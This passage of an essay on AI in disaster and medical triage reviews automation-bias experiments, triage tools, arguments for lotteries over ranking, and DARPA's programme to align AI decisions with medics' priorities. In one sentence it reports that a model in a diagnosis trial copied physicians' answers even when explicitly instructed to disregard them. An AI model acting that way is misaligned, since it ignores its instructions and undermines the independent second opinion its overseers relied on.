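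But loyalty is a poor basis for choosing between patients. A doctor who fights for their own patient is doing the job well, but a patient in the corridor may have nobody arguing for her. The Pittsburgh framework takes the decision away from the treating doctor, and Gessler and colleagues cite a similar argument that triage teams need protection from considerations that matter only to one patient's care. The duty of care is a good reason to let the treating doctor correct the facts and appeal, but a weaker reason to let that doctor decide.

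Clinicians also bring their own criteria. In the German survey, 69% said a patient's age would influence their triage decisions and 61% supported treating the youngest first. The version of the societies' guidance published that July forbids ranking patients by calendar age. A hospital that leaves the decision to clinicians therefore still needs a written rule and someone to check that they follow it.

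The remaining argument for leaving the decision to clinicians is that a person can notice an absurd recommendation and stop it, and can answer for the decision to the family and perhaps to a court. If the clinician approves every recommendation, the team has in practice delegated the decision to the AI system without anyone agreeing to it.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, many of whom would be candidates for a ventilator in a pandemic. The cases included test results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians chose among antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics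 for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw a model's score for each diagnosis.

On diagnoses where the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its scores chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. The bad advice led them both to give unnecessary treatments and to withhold necessary ones.

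An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 images, each with a suggested category supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column below combines the two before it in the experiment's ratio of 28 correct suggestions to 12 wrong ones.

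| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists err with a real product.

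Unlike those two experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) put participants under time pressure. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI model's estimate. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA test. As with a triage cut-off, a small shift near that line can change what happens to the patient.

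In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of the line after seeing a wrong estimate. The rate was the same with and without the countdown. But in these cases the experts missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. They also relied slightly more on the AI's estimates under time pressure, with an average of 0.54 rather than 0.48 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it.

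The 7% understates the risk from any single bad recommendation, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Still, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's recommendations rather than simply approving them. A 10-second countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure late in a long shift when patients are dying, and the experiment did not test fatigue. The common fear that exhausted staff will approve anything is plausible, but these results do not establish it.

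Training offers clinicians only limited protection against errors in AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious cases, and about 70% did. Those given a version containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice.

Some evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it completely.

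### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. Suppose a program answers a factual question, such as which of two patients is likelier to survive, and is right in a proportion *a* of cases. Review improves on the program only if:

share of wrong answers corrected × (1 − *a*) > share of right answers overturned × *a*

If a program is right in 90 of every 100 cases and a review team overturns 5% of those right answers, the team introduces 4.5 errors. It must then correct 45% of the program's ten wrong answers to match the program's accuracy without review. At the same rate of overturning right answers, the team must correct a larger share of the errors when the program is more accurate.

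The mammogram table shows both failures. A person who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists did about as well, and the other two groups did worse because they followed most of the bad suggestions and still departed from nearly a fifth of the good ones. The pathologists did better on the whole, since AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But AI rarely moved their estimates across the 25% line, and when it did, they were wrong more often than right (38 times against 29). Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the experts were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, correct or not.

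Physicians can gain little from using a language model even when it is better at diagnosis than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

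One proposed explanation was that the physicians did not know how to prompt the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore used the same cases and scoring but customised GPT-4 (since overtaken by much stronger models) to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's and criticise both. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and between 82% and 85% with the tool, while the model alone scored 87%. Much of the earlier shortfall seems to have come from the way people used the model, but physicians using the tool still did not outscore the model alone.

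These comparisons concern facts, which do not determine what a ranking should maximise. But a team that chooses well what to maximise can still pick the wrong patient if it mishandles the estimate of survival.

### Triage tools in real use

Laboratory cases cannot show what happens in a working emergency service. Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool in three emergency departments of one American health system, comparing the 180 days before each department introduced it with the 180 days after. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe how the tool works and summarise its effects in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026).

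The tool takes a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. It uses these to predict the chance that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, need emergency surgery within 12 hours, or need admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5, with the explanation described above. The nurse can choose another level.

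After the departments began using the tool, nurses assigned level 3, the vague middle category, to 39.7% of visits, down from 48.8%. Levels 4 and 5 together rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, which sent more patients to faster treatment areas. The median visit shortened from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff.

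The study had no simultaneous control group, and the sites introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was also changing emergency care. Several of the later analysis's authors work for the corporate group that makes the tool. More importantly, we can't tell from shorter visits whether nurses caught the tool's errors. Nurses could have moved patients out of level 3 whether they used the tool wisely or accepted its output automatically. On an ordinary day, a patient wrongly placed in level 4 may get a second look in the fast-track area, but in a disaster, a low priority might mean no treatment.

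The trial by Spangler and colleagues comes closer to rationing, because it included only situations in which at least two patients needed an ambulance and one was free. Between February 2021 and December 2024, a computer randomly assigned 1,245 of these situations to one of two groups. In half, the dispatcher saw which patient the program rated at highest risk. In the other half, the program recorded its rating but didn't show it. Dispatchers in both groups consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding where to send the ambulance.

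The researchers judged each choice by applying a standard early warning score to the vital signs that crews later recorded. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, or one tied for sickest, in 68.3% of situations with the program and 62.5% without it. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the benefit is barely distinguishable from chance. The team also stopped before reaching its target of 1,500 situations. Every patient had already received a low priority, so the trial does not show how dispatchers would use such advice when lives obviously depended on it. It is still good evidence that people can keep the decision and choose somewhat better with a machine's help.

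Bean and colleagues got a very different result when they tested language models with the general public, in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Ranji describes the design in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*. Adults received common medical scenarios and had to decide whether and where to seek care, such as at an emergency room or with their own doctor. One group could ask a language model, and the other used whatever else they normally would. The models produced accurate diagnoses and triage advice when given the scenarios directly, but accuracy dropped dramatically when people described the same scenarios to them.

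Participants contributed to the failure by leaving out important details or misreading the first reply, and the models contributed because they sometimes gave too much weight to a single word or answered differently when the symptoms were similar. In another study that Ranji describes, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health written cases, which removed the problem of incomplete descriptions. ChatGPT Health still advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately in more than half of the emergencies. Its advice was more accurate when a case included vital signs or laboratory results.

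The nurses in Taylor's study measured a patient's pulse and oxygen and entered them in fixed fields, while the people in Bean's trial had to decide for themselves what to mention. In a flood, a tool at a staffed hospital entrance would resemble Taylor's study, and a chatbot advising stranded families on whether to call for rescue would resemble Bean's trial. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but that protects patients much less when the human lacks the training to recognise bad advice.

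### Designs meant to keep review real

Perhaps the most intuitive safeguard is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomising sessions so that physicians saw the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Physicians scored 85% overall when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first.

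Judging first may still be useful. The model was better than the physicians on average, so anything that increased its influence tended to raise their scores. An independent first judgement should help most when the model is wrong, but the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. Physicians who judged first scored higher in 36% of cases after they saw the model's opinion and lower in 8%.

The trial also found that physicians' answers could influence the model's. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list, which was meant to be independent, 48% of the time, against 3% when the model went first. This sometimes happened even when the model was explicitly instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A hospital could avoid this by running the model first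 and hiding its answer until the clinician has committed to one. A risk score based only on vital signs and laboratory results does not have this problem, because the clinician's opinion is not an input.

Another approach is for the system to show when it is unsure, or to withhold doubtful predictions. Jabbour and colleagues tested withholding by hiding the system's wrong predictions from some clinicians and displaying a message that the model deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message missed needed treatments more often than clinicians did in the opening cases without AI, and the effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in practice. The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative, yet many seem to have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The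 researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which were wrong.

The Swedish dispatchers saw a red mark when the program's confidence was high and an orange one when it was not. Everyone who saw a recommendation also saw its colour, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the colour helped. Explanations have been tested more directly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier experiment led by Jabbour in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. Adding explanations only reduced the loss to about nine points.

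Requiring reasons is a different kind of safeguard, and none of these experiments tested it. If staff must justify an override but can accept a recommendation with one click, a tired team will find it easier to agree. Requiring a reason either way would remove that advantage. The German guidance already calls for teams to document their decisions whichever way they go, though it was not written for AI recommendations. A triage team with 90 minutes for its first assessment, as in Pittsburgh, has time to write a sentence per patient, but a rescuer using START, who has less than one minute, does not. Staff may also soon start pasting the same sentence every time.

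These trials have not tested the multiple-eyes principle against automation bias either. If two doctors and a nurse see the same recommendation before they discuss a patient, they may all start from the same wrong number, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that anyone had checked it. If each of them recorded a separate estimate before seeing the recommendation, any disagreement with the machine would at least be visible before the ventilator went to someone else.

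## The case for equal chances instead of ranking

Some philosophers and disability scholars object to giving a ventilator to the patient most likely to live, whether a committee or a computer applies that rule, and even when a triage team has checked every estimate carefully. They argue that people who will all die without treatment have an equal claim to it, and that a fair lottery respects those claims better than a ranking.

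### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance. He would do the same if there were fifty others instead of five.

His argument starts with a case in which David owns the drug. David may keep it, because his death is worse for him than the deaths of five strangers, who have no claim on his property. If David may save himself, then a friend who owns the drug may save him too, so nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are more of them. If someone replies that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Someone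 who cares equally about all six therefore has no reason to favour either side.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, questioned the inference from what David may do to what everyone else may do. Suppose a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Many people would forgive the second stranger for refusing to give up his own arm to save the first. It is harder to forgive a bystander who lets the first stranger die to save the second's arm, since the bystander loses nothing either way. Taurek accepts that the bystander may save the arm. A hospital choosing between patients is in the bystander's position, not David's.

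The argument for a coin toss also applies less clearly to ventilators. Everyone who gets Taurek's drug survives, but of the three patients who need one ventilator, A stands to lose an 80% chance of living, B a 50% chance and C only a 20% chance. Taurek compares losses one person at a time and says that a large enough difference between two people's losses could persuade him to favor one of them. So a reader could accept everything he says about numbers and still choose A. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to hold that each patient stands to lose a life, whatever the odds.

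Taurek treats shared resources differently. He imagines a volcanic island with a large crowd at the north end, a handful of people at the south end and one rescue ship that they all own. If nobody knew where they would be during an eruption, everyone could agree to send the ship to the larger group, because that policy gives each person the best chance. A similar argument supported ranking patients by survival. But if some islanders already live in the south, they know that the policy offers them less, and Taurek thinks they could reasonably reject it. People with severe lung disease are in a similar position, because they know long before a pandemic that a ranking by survival will probably put them near the bottom.

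Disability scholars add that a prognosis partly reflects how society has treated someone. A person who spent years without a specialist or decent housing may arrive at the hospital with damaged lungs, and ranking patients by prognosis then disadvantages them again. More accurate prediction would not solve this, because the damage does lower their chance of survival. The argument is weaker when a poor prognosis is unrelated to past disadvantage, as when a previously healthy person has a massive stroke. A lottery would not repair the earlier injustice, but it would keep the hospital from adding to it.

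### Broome on fairness

The philosopher John Broome gives lotteries a more limited role. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when fairness requires a random choice. According to Piller's reconstruction of his answer in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and a person has a claim to something if others owe it to them. If two patients have equal claims to one ventilator, the only perfectly fair outcome is that neither gets it. But then a patient who could have been saved would die, so the second-best option is a lottery that gives both an equal chance.

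Broome treats fairness as one moral reason among several and thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway.

When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance but still gives those with weaker claims some chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with the example of one person who needs a medicine to save her life and another who needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a weighted lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and Hooker sees no reason to risk the first person's life even that much. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend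 a lottery when claims are so unequal, because it would be more unfair for the person with the weaker claim to win than to be left out. Weighted lotteries make most sense when claims are close in strength.

The theory does not settle whether A, B and C have equal claims. Their claims are equal if sick people have a claim to treatment, but A's is four times as strong as C's if the claim is to the expected benefit of treatment. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) uses the Oregon plan for rationing health care, and its treatment of disabilities, as an example of the conflict between those two aims.

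### Three lotteries and their cost

"Use a lottery" can mean at least three things. An equal lottery gives every patient who needs a ventilator the same chance of getting one. A lottery with a minimum chance of benefit excludes patients who fall below it, then gives the rest equal chances. A weighted lottery includes everyone but gives some patients better chances, which can depend on how likely they are to survive or on other factors, such as living in a poor neighbourhood.

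The expected number of survivors is each patient's chance of getting the ventilator multiplied by their chance of surviving with it, added up over all patients. In the table, the lottery with a minimum uses a 25% chance of survival as the cut-off.

| Rule | A's chance of the ventilator | B's | C's | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Equal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
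| Lottery with a minimum | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Lottery weighted by survival | 53% | 33% | 13% | 0.62 |

In the last row, A's chance is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2), and B's and C's are calculated the same way. The lottery with a minimum saves slightly more people than the weighted one, but only because it excludes C. If its cut-off were lowered to 10%, C would qualify and all three would have equal chances.

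None of these rules gives the three patients an equal chance of survival, as Taurek's coin toss did for his six people. To do that, a hospital would have to favour the patients least likely to benefit. C would get the ventilator 61% of the time and A only 15%, each patient would have a 12% chance of living, and the expected number of survivors would fall to 0.36. Few people would defend that, so supporters of equal chances need to explain why hospitals should equalise the chance of treatment rather than the chance of survival.

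How many more people die under a lottery than under ranking depends on how much the patients' chances of survival differ. The next table shows the expected number of survivors when the same choice arises 100 times.

| Chances of survival | Ranking | Weighted by survival | Equal lottery | Lives lost by an equal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50%, 20% | 80 | 62 | 50 | 30 |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 60 | 51 | 50 | 10 |
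| 52%, 50%, 48% | 52 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

### Whether the lives are worth it

Critics of equal lotteries say that the last column is decisive, at least in the first row. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examined eight simple principles, including a lottery, and concluded that none was enough on its own. Their preferred system favours younger people, but it also takes account of prognosis and the number of lives saved, and includes a lottery. In 2020, Emanuel and colleagues applied similar thinking to COVID-19 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) summarises their advice as maximising benefits first and drawing lots only among patients with similar prognoses. Under that advice, A would get the ventilator without a draw.

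Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that patients' lives can be equally worthy while their claims to a ventilator differ, and that exact ties are rare. He also rejects the idea that a lottery relieves doctors of responsibility, since someone has to decide to hold it.

One answer is that hospitals do not know the chances this precisely. In *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Sekulić, Likić and Matas (2020) argue that nobody should move a ventilator to a patient with supposedly better prospects, because outcomes cannot be predicted exactly. They propose treating the most severely ill first, not holding a lottery, and concede that this stops working once new cases overwhelm intensive care. Uncertainty is a good reason to ignore the difference between a 52% and a 48% chance, but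 not the difference between 80% and 20%, unless the estimates are close to worthless.

A second answer accepts that a lottery would save fewer people. Under a ranking, the same kinds of patient lose every time, and a society might choose to have fewer survivors in order to give those patients a chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a moderate version of this view, in which numbers count but the value of a coin toss can outweigh a small difference, such as that between a million people and a million and one. For ventilators, this view supports a lottery in the bottom row of the table but probably not in the top row, where the fairer procedure would lead to thirty more deaths.

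Lotteries are also unpopular. Thomas and colleagues asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. On a scale from 0 to 100, half the respondents rated their agreement with using a lottery, and the other half rated their agreement with selection by a committee of expert doctors. The average was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country. Thomas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch students chose between two patients who needed one bed. Most students said the two were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin. A hospital that adopted a lottery would have to work hard to justify it to the public, although these results do not show that lotteries are unfair.

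### Why a queue is not a lottery

First come, first served favors people who can reach a hospital quickly, so it isn't a natural lottery, even though nobody chooses when to fall ill. Suppose B and C fall ill in the same hour. B lives near the hospital and has a car, while C uses a wheelchair, has no insurance and puts off going because of the bill. If one ventilator is left, C has almost no chance of getting it, and anyone who knew both patients could have predicted that.

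According to *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Persad and colleagues rejected waiting lists because these favour well-off people and are open to corruption. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that a queue encourages crowding at hospitals and penalises people who fall ill later in an epidemic, perhaps because they followed advice to keep their distance. Participants in a discussion study, *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, at first preferred a queue to a lottery, which they found inappropriate for decisions about lives. As they talked, they began to worry that people with better access to a hospital would arrive sooner.

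*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) notes that many health systems used queues for scarce COVID-19 drugs. A queue needs almost no staff or planning.

### The Pittsburgh drug lotteries

When UPMC, the health system linked to the University of Pittsburgh, had too little of the COVID-19 antiviral remdesivir in May 2020, it tried a weighted lottery instead. Douglas White, whose proposal with Bernard Lo underlies the Pittsburgh ventilator framework, helped design the lottery. White writes in *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications* that each patient's baseline chance was the number of available courses divided by the number of patients expected before the next delivery. With 20 courses for an expected 80 patients, the baseline would be 25%.

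Staff then adjusted the baseline, partly to account for prognosis. Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of a talk by the UPMC pharmacist Erin McCreary lists a 25% increase for essential workers, another 25% for people from the most deprived areas, and a 50% reduction for patients who would probably die of an underlying condition within a year. If these percentages are relative to the baseline, an essential worker in the example would have a 31% chance and a patient with a terminal illness 12.5%. In June, UPMC also raised the chances of pregnant patients, because the drug might save two lives.

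The results were modest, about what a 25% advantage should produce. Across 23 hospitals, essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods made up 56% of patients and received 61% of the drug, according to Medical Xpress' *Weighted "lottery" provides greater access to scarce COVID-19 medications* (2021). White points out that a lottery also lets researchers learn whether the drug works by comparing winners with losers, because chance decides who gets it.

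A second, better-documented lottery allocated Evusheld, an antibody treatment to prevent COVID-19 in people with weak immune systems. In December 2021, UPMC expected 450 doses. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*. A committee spent two weeks designing it. Software searched medical records for eligible people, so that nobody had to ask for the drug or rely on a doctor's referral. The committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 people at highest risk and gave two entries to each of the 1,800 who lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A team that could not see patients' identities ran the draw with an online random number generator, and two of its members checked that the draw followed the protocol.

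People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 29.1% of the doses, compared with 16.6% in simulated draws without the double entry. Black patients won 9.1%, compared with 7.1% in the simulations. The draw worked as designed, but much of the inequality returned afterwards. Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated calls, and most of the rest turned out to be ineligible. Only 3 of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners.

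A lottery for ventilators would be harder to run than one for doses. Unused doses can be kept for the next day's draw, but a patient who loses a draw for a ventilator could die while a machine sits idle. To avoid this, the hospital would have to draw among whoever is waiting when a ventilator becomes free, which brings back some of the advantage of arriving early. It would also have to decide whether patients already on ventilators go back into the draw. UPMC's second lottery was also less harsh because everyone in the highest-risk group was eventually offered a dose.

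### What is left for AI

An equal lottery needs no survival estimates, so a predictive model would have no role in it. A lottery that excludes patients below a minimum chance of survival requires someone to judge who falls below it, and a lottery weighted by survival requires an estimate for every patient. A hospital that banned AI from ranking patients could therefore still use the same model to set the odds in a weighted lottery.

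Software can still find everyone who belongs in the draw, as it did in Pittsburgh, and a language model might catch people whose eligibility appears only in a doctor's notes. A person missing from the list has no chance at all, and McCreary and colleagues cite earlier findings that Black patients are more likely to have incomplete records. The draw also depends on accurate forecasts of how many patients will arrive. If 120 arrive instead of the expected 80, a 25% baseline chance would produce about 30 winners for 20 treatment courses.

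A random number generator can run the draw without AI. Some language models favour random selection when asked to choose between patients, but if a model simply names a patient, the others have no evidence that they had the same chance. To make the draw auditable, staff would fix the patient list and the lottery weights beforehand, take the random numbers from a source they cannot control, and keep a record so that a family that suspected cheating could have an outsider repeat the calculation.

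On this view, AI may help most by reducing the number of lotteries needed, for example by locating spare ventilators or free beds in other hospitals. If A, B and C had two ventilators between them, an equal lottery would save one person on average, compared with 0.8 for a perfect ranking with only one ventilator.

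## The case for delegating to an AI that copies a trusted person's priorities

Rankings and lotteries both require a hospital to choose one rule for everybody, and experienced people disagree about what that rule should be. A commander or senior doctor could instead hand triage decisions to an AI system built to choose as they would. In 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, launched a programme called In the Moment to develop and test this idea.

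### Decisions without a correct answer

Developers usually test an AI system against known answers, such as biopsy results for a program that reads scans. DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, concerns decisions that have no such answers, because trusted people disagree, time and supplies are short, and values conflict. Its main example is combat triage, but it also mentions disaster relief.

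The launch announcement, DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), borrows a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often outline the same organ slightly differently, so researchers consider a program comparable to them if its outline falls within the spread of theirs. DARPA proposed to give a program and a group of trusted medics the same hard cases, then check whether the program's choices fall within the medics' range.

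The comparison is imperfect because radiologists who outline an organ differently are making small errors in locating a real edge, whereas two medics who disagree about whether to treat an attacker before his victim are not. If all the medics share a prejudice, a program with the same prejudice will score well.

A better argument for copying is based on responsibility. DARPA describes a combat hospital led by a senior officer trained as a trauma surgeon, who would probably be held responsible for every decision made there, including a machine's. The officer cannot be at every bedside, and if they must answer for the machine's choices, it seems reasonable for the machine to choose as they would have. Priorities can also change from one operation to the next, and a rule fixed in advance might not allow for that.

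DARPA wanted systems that could decide without a person approving each choice, and it excluded designs that required that approval. This is full delegation, unlike advisory tools that leave each decision to a clinician.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

Researchers first have to describe the person they want to copy. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four attributes that the programme measured:

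- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients connected to the medic's own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far medics put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Participants reveal these tendencies by choosing between options in short scenarios. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per scenario. They used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one trial and 6 in the next, and used the answers to estimate a probability curve. The curve can distinguish a medic who always makes moderate choices from one who swings between extremes, even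 if their averages are the same.

The alignment score measures how closely a machine's pattern of choices matches a person's. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the person's distribution, Q is the machine's and M is the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score on the scale DARPA suggested, from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment. Suppose a medic treats the victim before the attacker in 80% of cases. A machine that does so in 50% of cases would score 0.93, and one that does so in 20% would score 0.72. The score can show which of two machines is closer to the medic, but 0.72 does not mean that the machine copies 72% of the medic's decisions.

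A profile may also miss how someone reaches a decision. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney. Participants weighed the same facts about patients differently and followed different decision processes, including shortcuts to simplify the choice. Two people with the same profile could therefore decide an unfamiliar case differently. More encouragingly, McVay and colleagues report that their participants' answers predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

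### How the machine picks an option

The software company Kitware built some of the programme's decision-making systems. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe its method. A language model reads the scenario and gives each option a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute, a step the researchers call regression. It sees a definition of the attribute and five scored examples, and must write its reasoning before each score. Simple arithmetic then selects the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile. With two attributes, the distance is:

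distance = √((merit score − merit target)² + (affiliation score − affiliation target)²)

Suppose a driver from the medic's own unit causes a crash, and a stranger is injured while helping the other victims. Medic X has a merit target of 0.8 and an affiliation target of 0.3, while medic Y's targets are 0.3 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from X | Distance from Y |
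|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the stranger first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The system treats the stranger first on behalf of X and the driver first on behalf of Y. Neither attribute measures how badly the patients are hurt. To account for severity, the designers would have to add it as a third attribute or use the method only for patients with similar injuries. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has more serious injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. An unadjusted model treats the thief first, but a model told to reward moral merit treats the other person first.

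Separating the scoring from the choice lets staff inspect the scores and apply a different person's profile without running the model again. It also reduces the influence of the model's own preferences. When Adams and colleagues simply told models which priorities to follow, the models struggled to choose options that rated low on every attribute.

The method was not very accurate, though, at least with small models. It found the closest option in 55% to 56% of cases on a set of everyday moral questions and another of chatbot answers, compared with roughly half for random choice. In a separate comparison, the researchers ran each model several times and averaged its scores. A small model then reached 58% on the moral questions and 59% on the chatbot answers, and a much larger one reached 59% and 68%. All these models were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and neither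 test involved patients.

An earlier test did use triage cases. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 scenarios and described the desired priority in the model's instructions. They sampled the model repeatedly and counted answers given under the opposite instructions as votes against an option. The best model, Llama 2 13B, improved from matching the target about half the time to 83% when the target was high on an attribute and 86% when it was low. But another model, Falcon-7B, fell from 61% to 47% on high targets. The researchers had also designed the options so that people could easily see which attribute each one expressed.

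### Do medics trust a machine that resembles them?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by an AI system that matched their profile, an unadjusted baseline and a system that matched them poorly. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

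The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. Chance alone would rarely produce such results in a sample of this size, but the relationship is weak. Alignment accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22 squared), and the rest must come from other things, perhaps including how trusting each medic was to begin with. If both measures follow bell curves and you pick two ratings at random, the better-aligned system will have the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference.

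Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because a direct choice removes differences in how generously people rate and counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. Both options were AI systems, so the 85% does not measure how many medics would let a machine make their decisions.

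Kitware has described the goal of the programme's second phase in two different ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) uses the same figures for the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a far more ambitious goal.

Earlier trials had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics on two other attributes, how much they valued saving the most lives and how much they valued survivors' quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either. The team then shortened the scenarios, displayed a standard estimate of injury severity and ran another trial, in which alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the researchers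 rescored the same trial with a new method. Rescoring after seeing the results makes a chance positive finding more likely, so the evaluation with 64 participants is better evidence.

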